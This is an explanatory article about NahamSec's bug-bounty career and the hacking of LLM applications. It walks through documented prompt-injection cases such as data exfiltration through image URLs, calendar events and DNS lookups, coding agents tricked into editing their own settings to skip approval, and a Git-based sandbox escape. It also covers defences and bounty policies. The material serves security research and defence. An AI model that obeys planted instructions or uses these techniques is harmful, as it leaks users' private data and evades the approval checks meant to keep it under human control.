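# NahamSec on hacking applications built on large language models

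## Who is NahamSec, and what has he published on hacking AI applications?

Ben Sadeghipour, better known online as NahamSec, is a security researcher who made his name in bug bounties, programs in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. He now teaches bug hunting on YouTube and Twitch, and he founded NahamCon, a free online hacking conference. In recent years bounty hunters have also begun to target AI applications, products in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads text and then produces answers or takes actions. Examples include support chatbots and assistants that read your email. Sadeghipour's best-documented contribution to this subject is as a conference host. In December 2025, people who attack AI systems gave three of the seven talks at his conference.

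He became interested in security in his teens, and his own bounty work took off in 2014, according to *Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec)*, a speaker biography from NorthSec, a Montreal security conference. *Ben Sadeghipour*, a profile on the site of SANS, a security training institute, lists him as 25th on HackerOne and 95th on Bugcrowd, two platforms that run bounty programmes for companies. The same text was online by December 2024, so the ranks are at least that old and may have changed.

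The profile also credits him with helping to find over a thousand vulnerabilities at companies including Amazon, Apple, Airbnb, Lyft and Snapchat. That figure has not changed for years. It appears in BSidesSF's *Hackers dont care about scope* (2023), the listing for a talk he gave in San Francisco, and in the BSides Nashville notice for his May 2026 keynote. NorthSec's biography gives the total as "thousands" and adds Google, Zoom and the US Department of Defense to the list. None of these biographies breaks down the total by type of flaw, so it is unclear how many of the bugs, if any, were in AI applications.

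Before becoming a full-time content creator, he worked in research and community education at HackerOne and at Hadrian, which looks for weak points in its customers' internet-facing systems. The BSidesSF listing gives his title as VP of Research & Community. According to SC Media's *Ben Sadeghipour*, he also helped organise Hacktivitycon and the Red Team Village at the DEF CON hacking convention. More recently, Snyk's *Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec)* describes him as chief executive and co-founder of the training platform HackingHub and lists his YouTube subscribers at over 188,000. He advises Caido, which makes a tool for intercepting and altering web traffic.

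This is a web hacker's career. BSides Nashville lists web application security, bug bounty hunting and attack surface management among the subjects he teaches, but not AI. Attack surface management means keeping track of every point where an attacker could put something into a system or get something out.

### AI applications and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and continues it. Everything else in an AI application is ordinary software that controls what text the model gets and what happens to its output.

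The model's input usually has several parts. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text, such as "You are the support assistant for this shop. Discuss only orders and returns." The user's message and any earlier conversation follow. Many applications then add retrieved material, such as help pages, a shared document or website contents. The developer may also give the model a list of tools. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the input, and the model continues.

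Suppose a user asks an email assistant what the accountant wrote about an invoice. The model receives the system prompt and the question, and it produces a tool call to search the mailbox for "accountant invoice". The software runs the search and pastes the matching messages into the model's input, and the model summarizes them. This process is useful to an attacker because the software acts with the user's permissions, and anyone who can email the user can put words into the model's input.

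Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack on applications built on language models. The attacker supplies text, and the model follows the instructions in that text instead of those of its developer or user. He rightly places the weakness in the application, because a model on its own can write something rude or false, but it can't read a stranger's email unless an application connects it to a mailbox.

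This attack resembles SQL injection, which is familiar to web hackers. In SQL injection, someone types a fragment of database code into a form field, and a careless program passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as code. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the system prompt, the question and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past them.

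In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, they might type instructions into a shop's support chatbot that are meant to override its system prompt. The harm depends mostly on what the chatbot can access. If its tools can look up only the logged-in user's orders, the attacker may get a copy of the system prompt and screenshots of replies that embarrass the shop. If the tools can look up any customer's order, the same attack exposes other people's data.

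In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the model will later read on another person's behalf, and that person is the victim. Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, described a simple early case, a video with instructions deliberately added to the end of its transcript. When a user asked VoxScript, a ChatGPT plugin, to summarise the video, the plugin fetched the transcript and passed it to the model, instructions included. The user had no reason to read the transcript first. Willison called this the first attack of this kind he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT plugin.

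An attacker's text can reach a model through sources other than transcripts. Bugcrowd's advice to bounty hunters lists user prompts, uploaded documents, web content and logs. Logs are the least obvious of these. A web server commonly records parts of each request, so a stranger can write a line into a company's log by sending its site a suitably worded request. An AI assistant may then read that line when an engineer asks it to look through the file. The consequences Bugcrowd lists include exposed data, evaded policies, unauthorised actions and effects that spread from one tool to another.

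### The Snyk interview

"AI and hacking" can mean using language models to find flaws in ordinary software, or attacking products that have language models inside them. Sadeghipour's interview with Snyk, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, is mostly about the first.

Snyk's *How AI Impacts Reconnaissance and Bug Bounties* is an undated video of about 26 minutes. Its longest chapter, at a little over five minutes, covers how AI will affect incentives in bounty programmes. The opening discussion of AI's effect on bug hunting is nearly as long. Other chapters cover the risks of relying on AI-driven tools, the kinds of exploit AI is good at finding, the job market, whether using AI is lazy, and whether newcomers who don't use it are at a disadvantage. No chapter is dedicated to prompt injection. The nearest are "Does training AI pose a risk?", which lasts 100 seconds, and "How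 can we defend against AI?", which is slightly longer.

Snyk's written summary lists the questions but not Sadeghipour's answers. One heading, "AI accelerates, not replaces", reads like an opinion and probably condenses something he said, but the wording is Snyk's. It is too little evidence to attribute a theory of AI security to him.

His other recent work adds little on the subject. Snyk's profile of him lists two blog posts, from January and February 2026, both about capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text. BSides Nashville announced that he would give a keynote on 15 May 2026 but didn't give its title.

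### NahamCon and its Winter Edition

NahamCon dates back to at least June 2020, when Sadeghipour organised it with fellow hackers John Hammond, STÖK and TheCyberMentor. According to NahamCon (2021), that edition had seven hours of talks on the Saturday and three workshops on the Sunday, all on Sadeghipour's Twitch channel. Others have often presented the conference. YesWeHack (2024), a bounty platform that sponsors it, named Hammond, Joel Margolis and Justin Gardner as hosts of the May 2024 edition. Another edition followed on 22 and 23 May 2025.

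The Winter Edition took place on 17 and 18 December that year, with a live broadcast on Sadeghipour's YouTube channel (YesWeHack, 2025). NahamCon's *Winter Edition* lists STÖK as host, with a day of workshops, a day of talks, and a 36-hour capture-the-flag contest running across both. The contest had challenges in reverse engineering, mobile apps, web applications and open-source intelligence (research from public information), but AI was not an advertised category. The second day was largely about AI. NahamCon's programme was as follows.

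| Start (Pacific Time) | Speaker | Talk | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Rhynorater | Is It Time to Integrate AI as a Manual Hacker? | Hacking with AI |
| 10:35 | XHackerx007 | Breaking ASP Web Applications | Web applications |
| 11:35 | busfactor | Beyond the Prompt: The Art of Delivery and Exfiltration | Attacking AI |
| 12:05 | efaav | Breaking into Microsoft's Hidden Attack Surface | Microsoft's systems |
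| 12:35 | rez0 | Hacking AI Applications: Tactics, Techniques, and Terminology | Attacking AI |
| 2:05 | wunderwuzzi23 | Month of AI Bugs | Attacking AI |
| 2:55 | noperator | Scaling Vulnerability Research with LLMs | Hacking with AI |

Five of the seven talks concern AI, and three of those five are about attacking it. Those three slots took up 170 of the 325 minutes between the start of the first talk and the start of the last, or just over half. The longest slot of the day, 90 minutes, went to rez0. These times are rough because they include advertisements and host segments, but AI was clearly a major topic.

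The schedule is more limited as evidence about Sadeghipour himself. He founded the conference and his channel carried it, so he gave these speakers an audience. The ideas in the talks are the speakers' own, and their place on the programme does not mean he agrees with them.

The two talks, like the Snyk interview, are about hacking with AI. One speaker was Justin Gardner (Rhynorater), the 2024 co-host, who also presents the podcast *Critical Thinking*. The title of his December 2025 talk was a question, which he could answer for his own work by June 2026. In YesWeHack's *How LLMs are changing Bug Bounty* (2026), he explained how one model in particular had transformed his workflow and helped him find flaws faster. The other speaker, noperator, discussed using language models to do vulnerability research at a larger scale.

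Of the three speakers on attacking AI, Joseph Thacker (rez0) does the work most similar to Sadeghipour's. He is a full-time bounty hunter who also tests AI systems for weaknesses and, like Sadeghipour, advises Caido. Thacker says he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Ten months before the talk, he described his approach in *How to hack AI apps* (Thacker, 2025). In the first two parts, which are mostly guidance and links, he advises newcomers to learn how current models work and get comfortable using them before attacking anything. The third part, which he considered the new contribution, covers attack scenarios, including older kinds of web flaw that a prompt injection can trigger, and ends with methodology and tips for bounty hunters.

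The title of busfactor's talk includes the two ends of an indirect attack, delivery and exfiltration. Delivery means getting the planted text to where the model will read it. Exfiltration means moving private data out of the system to where the attacker can collect it.

Johann Rehberger, who goes by wunderwuzzi23, spoke about agents, AI applications that use many tool calls to carry out long tasks such as operating a computer or writing code. The title of his talk refers to August 2025, when he published a series of flaws in such products. One flaw let Google's coding agent Jules follow instructions written in Unicode characters invisible to a person viewing the page. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed the whole series for common patterns and found that every attack began with a language model reading content that somebody untrustworthy could have written.

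## How does a planted instruction lead to stolen data or an unwanted action?

An indirect prompt injection causes harm only if the attacker's text reaches the model and the model follows it. The model also needs access to something that matters, such as private data or a tool that can change things. To steal data, the attacker also needs a channel that carries it out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, so developers have tried to block each of them, with mixed results.

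Johann Rehberger and Joseph Thacker, who both spoke at Sadeghipour's December 2025 conference, have published much of the practical work on these attacks. In 2023 they worked together on a case that includes every step from the planted instruction to its result.

### Google Bard, 2023

That year Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs, so Bard would read text written by strangers. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he first used some of his old YouTube videos and a Google Doc to check that Bard would follow planted instructions. With Thacker and Kai Greshake, another prompt injection researcher, he then worked out what an attacker could do with this.

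Delivery was easy because anyone can share a Google Doc with someone who hasn't asked for it. If Bard later pulled that document into the victim's conversation, the attacker's text came with it. Rehberger's document looked like a notice from a legal department and contained an instruction to copy the first 20 words of the conversation into the address of an image.

The attack used an image to send the data out. Bard could write its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which the Bard website turned into a web page. Markdown includes an image by giving its address, and the browser requests the file from that address immediately, without a click. The address can have extra text on the end, which the server receiving the request can record. So if a model writes private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends that text to the attacker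 when it tries to load the image.

Google defended against this with a Content Security Policy, a set of rules sent with a web page that restricts where the browser may load images and other material from. Bard's policy blocked Rehberger's server but allowed any address on Google's own domains, where the public can run small programs through a service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote a script that copied any data in the requested address into a Google Doc he owned. The image request now went to Google, so the browser allowed it.

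Rehberger had to include worked examples before Bard put the words in the right place, and he joked at the end of the document that it had taken him ten tries. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and when he asked about it a month later, Google confirmed the fix. The Content Security Policy hadn't changed and images still loaded, so he guessed that Google was now filtering data out of image addresses.

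### The same chain in email and calendar assistants

More than two years later, almost the same trick worked on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes what happened when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant retrieved the last hour's messages, including an unopened one from the attacker. The attacker's message claimed that the assistant had to offer the user a feedback form about the search results and explained how to build the form's address.

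The form was a Google Form, hosted on the same domain as Google Docs, and Superhuman's Content Security Policy allowed images from that domain. A Google Form can also take an answer from its URL. The assistant put the contents of the user's emails into that URL and output it as an image, so the browser submitted the form when it tried to load the picture. One response leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The testers had hidden their text by making it white on a white background, but they didn't need to, because the user never had to open the message. Willison (2026) traced the leak to the one rule that let images load from Google's domain.

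PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman responded quickly, disabling the vulnerable features on Monday and releasing a first patch on Tuesday. The features relied on a list of trusted domains, which is unsafe if a stranger can host something untrustworthy on any of them. Rehberger had already found the same weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025. ChatGPT's list of safe image addresses covered part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests.

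A stricter image rule would not have fully protected Superhuman. Its assistant could also fetch web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor got it to open an address with text from the user's inbox attached. A Content Security Policy controls what the browser loads for a page and has no effect on requests made by an assistant's search tool. Restrictions on the search tool can also fail, and PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, the AI agent in Atlassian's workplace software, that bypassed an organisation's own controls on web search.

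In January 2026, researchers at the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini that needed no outside address. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's. It then followed the instructions, wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event, and told the victim the slot was free.

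Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* also reports that Google confirmed and addressed the flaw. The data left through a normal calendar feature, so blocking suspicious web requests would not have helped. A better safeguard would have been to stop Gemini from creating events when the user had only asked about their availability.

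Researchers call attacks like these "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The victim only has to use the assistant as intended.

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's emails, chats and files. The attacker's email sat in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code as the ways data could get out. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

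Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. The same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made."

### Coding agents

An email assistant can leak what it reads, but a coding agent can do more damage because it can edit files and run commands on a computer. In August 2025, Rehberger published a series of daily reports, mostly about coding agents. Willison's review of the first fifteen covers Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

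Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out the way Bard's images did. Jules had a tool for viewing websites, and Cursor could draw diagrams that contained image addresses. Claude Code was better protected because it asked the user before running most commands, but its makers had approved a few in advance, including ping, which checks whether another computer responds. To contact a computer by name, ping first looks the name up in the domain name system, the internet's address book. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it. An injected instruction could put stolen data into a name under that domain, and the attacker could read it in the server's records.

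An attacker who can make an agent run commands can control its machine as well as access its data. A planted request to download and launch a "support tool" led OpenHands to install malware that ran the attacker's commands. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found no protection against injected commands. One of Devin's tools could also make its machine reachable from the internet, so an attacker could connect to it.

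Some attacks change an assistant's settings files to disable the approval step that many developers rely on as a defence. GitHub Copilot required approval before it ran a command, but it could write to project files without approval, including the file that held its own settings. A planted instruction got it to turn on automatic approval, which let it run any command without checking with the user. Amp had a similar flaw that let it edit its own configuration to permit new commands and connect to new tools.

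Rehberger calls the general pattern the AI Kill Chain. A prompt injection creates a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority, and the program then calls tools automatically. Willison stresses that the calls are automatic. If a person actually reviews each action, the attack has a good chance of failing at that step.

Some companies fixed the flaws Rehberger reported, but Willison considered the number that had not done so after 90 or 120 days alarming. He thinks that in most of these cases a fix would have made the product much less useful. That seems plausible, since a coding agent that can't run commands or reach the internet can't do much of its job. Researchers have kept finding flaws. Black Hat Asia's *Bad Vibes* (2026), a conference talk, covered more than 70 serious vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and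 other agents, and attributed them to the same basic design choices. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (August 2026) described a coding agent that could leak data once a user opened a project containing the attacker's text and sent the agent a message.

### When a person has to approve

Asking the user to confirm each risky action works as a defense only if the requests cover the right actions and a person actually answers them. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a case where the first condition failed, and text planted in one sheet could lead to the theft of workbooks from across the victim's account. The attack needed no approval, even when the user had set ChatGPT to ask before every edit.

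Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, failed on the second condition. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the assistant waited for a click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension could forge the click in six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. The attacker forges a click rather than planting text, so this isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, but it shows that a confirmation step needs securing like any other part of an application.

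Another problem is that people who see dozens of approval requests a day stop reading them. Developers respond by approving harmless-looking actions in advance, which is how ping ended up on Claude Code's list.

### Ordinary web flaws that a model can trigger

Some attacks make a model omit information rather than leak it. In his February 2025 guide, Thacker gives the example of an AI security analyst that reviews suspicious traffic. An attacker can include a note in the traffic describing it as a known test that needs no alert. If the model treats the note as true, it won't report the break-in. Hidden text on a web page can similarly make a shopping assistant ignore rival products.

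Thacker also distinguishes between prompt injection as a flaw in itself and as a way to deliver older web attacks. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker gets code into a page that another user opens, and that user's browser runs it. Usually the attacker types the code into a comment or a profile, but in an AI application, the attacker can get the model to write it instead. If the site displays the model's answer without first making the code harmless, the browser runs it. The attacker still has to get the application to show that answer to another user, perhaps by planting instructions in material that the user's assistant will read.

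Thacker lists several other flaws that an attacker can reach through a model in this way:

| Flaw | What the attacker gets the model to do | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other users' data | Look up a record that belongs to someone else | Give the model's tools only the logged-in user's permissions |
| SQL injection | Pass a fragment of database code to a tool | Send commands and data to the database separately |
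| Path traversal | Call a tool through an altered route that leads elsewhere in the application | Accept only expected routes |
| Server-side request forgery | Use a browsing tool to fetch an internal page, such as one holding cloud passwords | Block internal addresses |
| Sandbox escape | Run code that breaks out of its isolated environment | Strengthen the isolation |

The flaws in the table have reliable fixes, most of which web developers have used for years, although Thacker says throughout the guide that prompt injection itself has no complete fix.

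He also suggests judging an application by how likely untrusted text is to get in and how much damage it could do. A chatbot with no tools scores low on both. An assistant that reads server logs and opens tickets for engineers is also hard to reach, because the attacker has to cause an error that puts the right text in the log, but a successful attack could do more damage. Each new tool can raise either the likelihood or the damage, so a product that was safe may not be safe after an update.

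### Filters, instructions and permissions

The cleanest defence would be to keep untrusted text away from the model, but Willison considers that unrealistic because people want these products to read email and web pages for them. Some designs make it even harder. The newsletter Executive Offense points out that the personal assistant Clawdbot connects to WhatsApp through the user's own phone number, so every message sent to that number becomes input for the agent.

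The next option is to filter the text. Thacker ranks removing known malicious phrases among the least effective measures, because a model will usually understand a reworded version. Miggo's researchers make a similar point about the Gemini attack. A filter can look for the recognisable fragments of code in SQL injection, but the text in the calendar invitation was a request that the user could plausibly have made. It was harmful only because a stranger had written it, so a filter that looks only at the words would have difficulty detecting it.

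Filters that use a trained model do better in principle, but many were developed for chatbots. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested 19 language models in 41,824 attack runs, covering 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Safety classifiers designed for conversations worked poorly against instructions planted in an agent's working environment. More capable models were not always more resistant, and models rarely refused outright. Hardening the agent's own instructions was the most effective single measure, though its effect on the agent's normal work varied by model.

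Results like these can overstate how well a defence works if the attacks stay the same, because a real attacker who is blocked will try different wording. *AutoDojo* (2026) simulates this by having a language model rewrite the planted text to get past each defence, at low cost. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the rewritten attacks succeeded more often against four of them. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison is still a good reason to distrust any defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks.

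The exception was Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. The check happens outside the agent's model, so a call that breaks the policy is blocked however persuasive the planted text is. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58% of the time in a Slack messaging environment, 19% in a banking one and never in an office workspace. With Progent, the average success rate across the three was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks tailored to the defence. Hand-written attacks aren't the hardest possible test, but *AutoDojo*'s automated search supports the same conclusion.

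In the Slack environment, the defense cut the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 47.5% to 20.8% and required about 15 times as many model calls. That may be worthwhile for an agent that strangers could otherwise hijack more than half the time. It doesn't seem worthwhile in the office workspace, where the share of completed tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although the undefended agent had already resisted every attack in the test.

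Thacker's guide suggests simpler limits, such as capping the number of tools an agent can use in one turn, or barring it from further actions once it has read a web page. If the second rule also covered calendars, it would have stopped Gemini from creating an event after it read the attacker's invitation. It would also have stopped Gemini from scheduling a follow-up meeting after reading an invitation, even if the user had asked for both.

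## Are AI applications a new attack surface, and which flaws earn a bounty?

No published statement by Sadeghipour has been found on how he sees AI applications as a target or what hunters should learn about them. Other hackers have written about both but disagree about how much is new. Some see the model as a new way for attackers to get in, while others think most of the damage comes from flaws that web hackers already know. This disagreement affects what a hunter should study and what a company will pay for, since companies are more willing to pay for a flaw they can fix.

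### Why AI applications look different

A hunter testing an ordinary web application looks for places where the software mishandles input, but in an AI application, anything the model reads can act as an instruction. 0DIN's *AI Hacking 101*, a beginner's guide from a bounty programme for AI flaws, says the bug might be a single sentence, or a hidden instruction in a report on the code-sharing site GitHub. Instructions can also come through images or speech. Thacker describes an image whose instructions the model can read but a person can't see, and an automated sales caller that the person on the phone persuades to change its records.

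Models also behave differently from one run to the next. A SQL injection that works once will normally keep working until someone changes the code, but a prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A company that tries to reproduce the attack may therefore see nothing wrong, so Thacker tells hunters to include screenshots and videos in every report. Fixes are also hard to confirm, because a few failed attempts don't prove that the attack has stopped working.

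Permissions are harder to set as well. Developers usually decide in advance what each part of a program may do. David Brockler of the security firm NCC Group argues in South's podcast episode *Your AI is not as secure as you think it is* that this doesn't work for language models, because how far you can trust one depends on what it has just read. An ordinary permission check would not have stopped the Gemini calendar attack, for example, because Gemini was allowed both to read the calendar and to create events.

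Companies have given some of these systems extensive access. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026), Dave Gerry, chief executive of Bugcrowd, predicts that AI agents will become the number one attack vector. His company sells the kind of testing that would then be needed. Axios also notes that many recent incidents involved agents acting in unintended ways, rather than one agent hacking another to break into an organisation.

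### Haddix's case for testing the whole system

Jason Haddix, founder of the security company Arcanum, treats the model as one target among several. His BSides Seattle keynote, *Attacking AI* (Haddix, 2026), drew on three years of testing AI systems that companies were already using. He had also explained his method in a video with the YouTuber Network Chuck, which he announced in *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1* of his newsletter, Executive Offense.

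"AI red teaming" often means getting a model to say something harmful or forbidden. Coconote's notes on the video describe this as only a small part of a security test, because an attacker may be more interested in stealing data or triggering actions. A flaw could be in a customer service bot, an internal tool for employees, or a system that analyses data in the background.

The notes list six steps: identifying the inputs, attacking the surrounding ecosystem, attacking the model, attacking the prompt engineering, attacking the data, and pivoting to other systems. For a support chatbot, the inputs might include uploaded receipts and old support tickets as well as the chat window. The ecosystem would include the software that stores conversations and the pages where staff read them. Attacking the prompt engineering could mean extracting the system prompt and looking for wording that overrides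 it. To pivot, the tester would use access gained through the chatbot to reach another system, such as the company's order database. Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)* groups the steps slightly differently and lists the application itself as a target.

Thacker's method also starts with the inputs. He tries to get the system prompt early because it often reveals what the application can do. He then checks which outside material the model reads and whether an attacker can change it. Next he looks for ways to get data out, such as images, links and email. After that he tests for ordinary web flaws, including some that directly cost the company money. For example, if every request to a paid model costs a few cents, an attacker may be able to run up a large bill by repeatedly sending expensive requests.

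He calls the places where data enters "sources" and the places where it leaves "sinks", as does Brockler. The terms come from ordinary software security, where testers have long traced untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it can do harm. So even the people who think AI applications are different approach them with a familiar method.

### When prompt injection is only the way in

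A researcher called Metnew found a way to run commands outside the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack used Git, which most developers use to track changes to their code. In a June 2026 comment, PentesterLab (2026), a training site for web hackers, argued that the prompt injection was not the most interesting part of the attack.

Git keeps its records and settings in a folder named .git. It can create a "worktree", a folder holding another working copy of the same project. Claude Code let a worktree have the name .git, so Git could treat files supplied by an attacker as its own records. To exploit this, the attacker prepared a project with planted instructions that got Claude Code to create the worktrees and move between them. Once Git and Claude Code identified the folders differently, the attacker could write files outside the project. The attacker then changed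 what the computer's command line runs when it starts, and so could run code outside the sandbox.

The prompt injection got the agent to take these steps, but the flaw was in how Claude Code handled folders and where it allowed files to be written. PentesterLab recommends looking for similar mistakes in any product that runs Git on a stranger's project, including code-hosting sites and automated build systems that don't use AI.

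Attackers don't always need prompt injection. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an AI agent took over the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours. It used a simple SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web security, which exposed 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts.

These cases are strong evidence that hunters should learn web security before they attack AI applications, but they don't show that prompt injection is a minor problem. Fixing the folder mistake keeps Claude Code inside its sandbox, where a planted instruction could still get it to damage the project it is working on.

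### Google's bug bounty event

Hunters found both kinds of flaw at Google's LLM bugSWAT, a 2023 event for testing its AI products. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes what Carta found there with Thacker and Justin Gardner. Google accepted fewer than 20 people. Its engineers sat with some of them in a Las Vegas hotel suite and checked the source code when the hunters had questions.

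Thacker had already found a flaw in Bard's image feature. He uploaded a picture from one account and copied the file's location from his browser's request. He put that location into a request from a second account, and Bard described the first account's picture. The server had not checked who owned the file, a flaw that bug hunters call an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The missing check was an ordinary web flaw, but Bard made the consequences worse because it could read out any text in the picture.

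The second finding was in Google Cloud's control panel, where Google had recently added AI features. The panel attached a signature to each query so that nobody could alter it. Since a signature can't cover itself, Carta could add as many copies of it as he liked, and the server seemed to check every one. A query with ten copies took about 0.9 seconds, and one with a million took 109 seconds. An attacker could have sent thousands of these queries to tie up part of Google's service.

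Thacker then asked whether they could forge a signature. An engineer checked the code and found that the secret key was a sentence written directly into it, when it should have been random and stored elsewhere. The engineers debated in front of the hunters whether a question deserved a bounty, and decided it did.

Carta and Gardner made the last discovery in Japan, after Google had extended the competition and connected Bard to Gmail. Like Rehberger's team, they got Bard to put private text into the address of an image. They got past Google's Content Security Policy with a page on google.com that redirected the browser to a server they had rented from Google. Bard would not output that server's address, so they disguised part of it with web encoding.

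| Finding | Did it depend on the model? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' images | No | Not given |
| Repeated signatures | No | $1,000 and a $5,000 bonus |
| Signing key in the code | No | $1,000 |
| Email sent out through Bard | Yes | $20,000 and a $1,337 bonus |

Three of the four findings would have been flaws in a product without a language model. The fourth, the email theft, earned $21,337 of the $28,337 that Carta itemises, or about three-quarters. The three hunters made around $50,000 in total, so its share of the full amount may be different. The email theft also required ordinary web skills, since the data could not have left without the redirect. In the version Carta describes, he and Gardner typed the prompt into Bard themselves. A real attacker would have had to get it to the victim, as Rehberger's team did.

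### Who is responsible for fixing it?

When a flaw involves both a model and the software around it, a hunter has to work out which company should receive the report. Thacker's guide borrows an idea from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever they build on it.

In his version, the model's maker is responsible for its training and basic behaviour. The application's developer is responsible for almost everything else, including logins, permissions, tool calls and the private data that the application uses. The developer also has to make the model's output safe to display. If an attacker steals an email by getting the model to put its text in an image address, the developer is responsible, even if another company made the model. Users only have to use the application responsibly, follow their employer's rules and report any flaws they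 find.

The model maker and the developer share responsibility for resisting prompt injection. Thacker compares this with SQL injection, where developers must use the safeguard that the database company provides. The comparison overstates what model makers provide, because they have no equivalent safeguard to offer. It is fairer to expect developers to limit the damage.

The division is clearest when a shop builds its chatbot on another company's model. If the chatbot shows one customer another customer's order, the shop has to fix the flaw. OpenAI and Google are harder cases because they make both the models and the applications, so a hunter who has found the right company may still have to choose between its programmes.

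### What companies pay for

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer's policy forbids. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets a rude answer on their own screen, no other user has lost anything. Thacker warns that bounty programmes usually don't accept jailbreaks unless they ask for them. Most applications run on another company's model, so the application's developer can add filters but can't retrain the model.

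OpenAI (2026) followed this approach when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. The programme covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show that the harm is plausible and material. Flaws that let people use data or features beyond their permissions go to OpenAI's separate security programme.

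A hijacking attack must also work at least half the time to earn a bounty. This gives OpenAI's staff a good chance of reproducing it, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten could still compromise about 100 people if the attacker emailed 1,000 and they all used the assistant on that message.

Google announced its own AI Vulnerability Reward Program in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The top reward was $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. The exclusion probably covers prompt injection on its own, not every theft that begins with one, but it gives hunters a strong reason to lead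 their reports with the stolen data.

Some programmes do accept jailbreaks, and 0DIN lists them as one of the two main things it rewards. Some cases fall between a harmless jailbreak and an attack on another user. A customer might get a car maker's chatbot to agree to sell a truck for one dollar, or an airline's chatbot to promise a refund. The company itself could lose money, but Thacker hesitates to call these vulnerabilities because they have no complete fix.

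Even an attack on another user can fail to qualify for a bounty. *Leaking YouTube creators' private videos* (javoriuski, 2026) describes an attack on Ask Studio, an assistant that summarises the comments on a creator's channel. The hunter posed as YouTube's support staff in a comment and instructed the assistant to begin its answer with an official-looking notice, which it did. An attacker could post a friendly comment first and edit it later, since YouTube doesn't notify creators of edits. The creator only had to click one of YouTube's suggested questions.

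Google rejected the report because the attack "required social engineering", meaning it relied on deceiving a person. The hunter then changed the comment so that the assistant added a link containing the title of one of the channel's videos, possibly a private one. If the creator clicked the link, the title went to the attacker's server. Google still didn't accept this as a bug.

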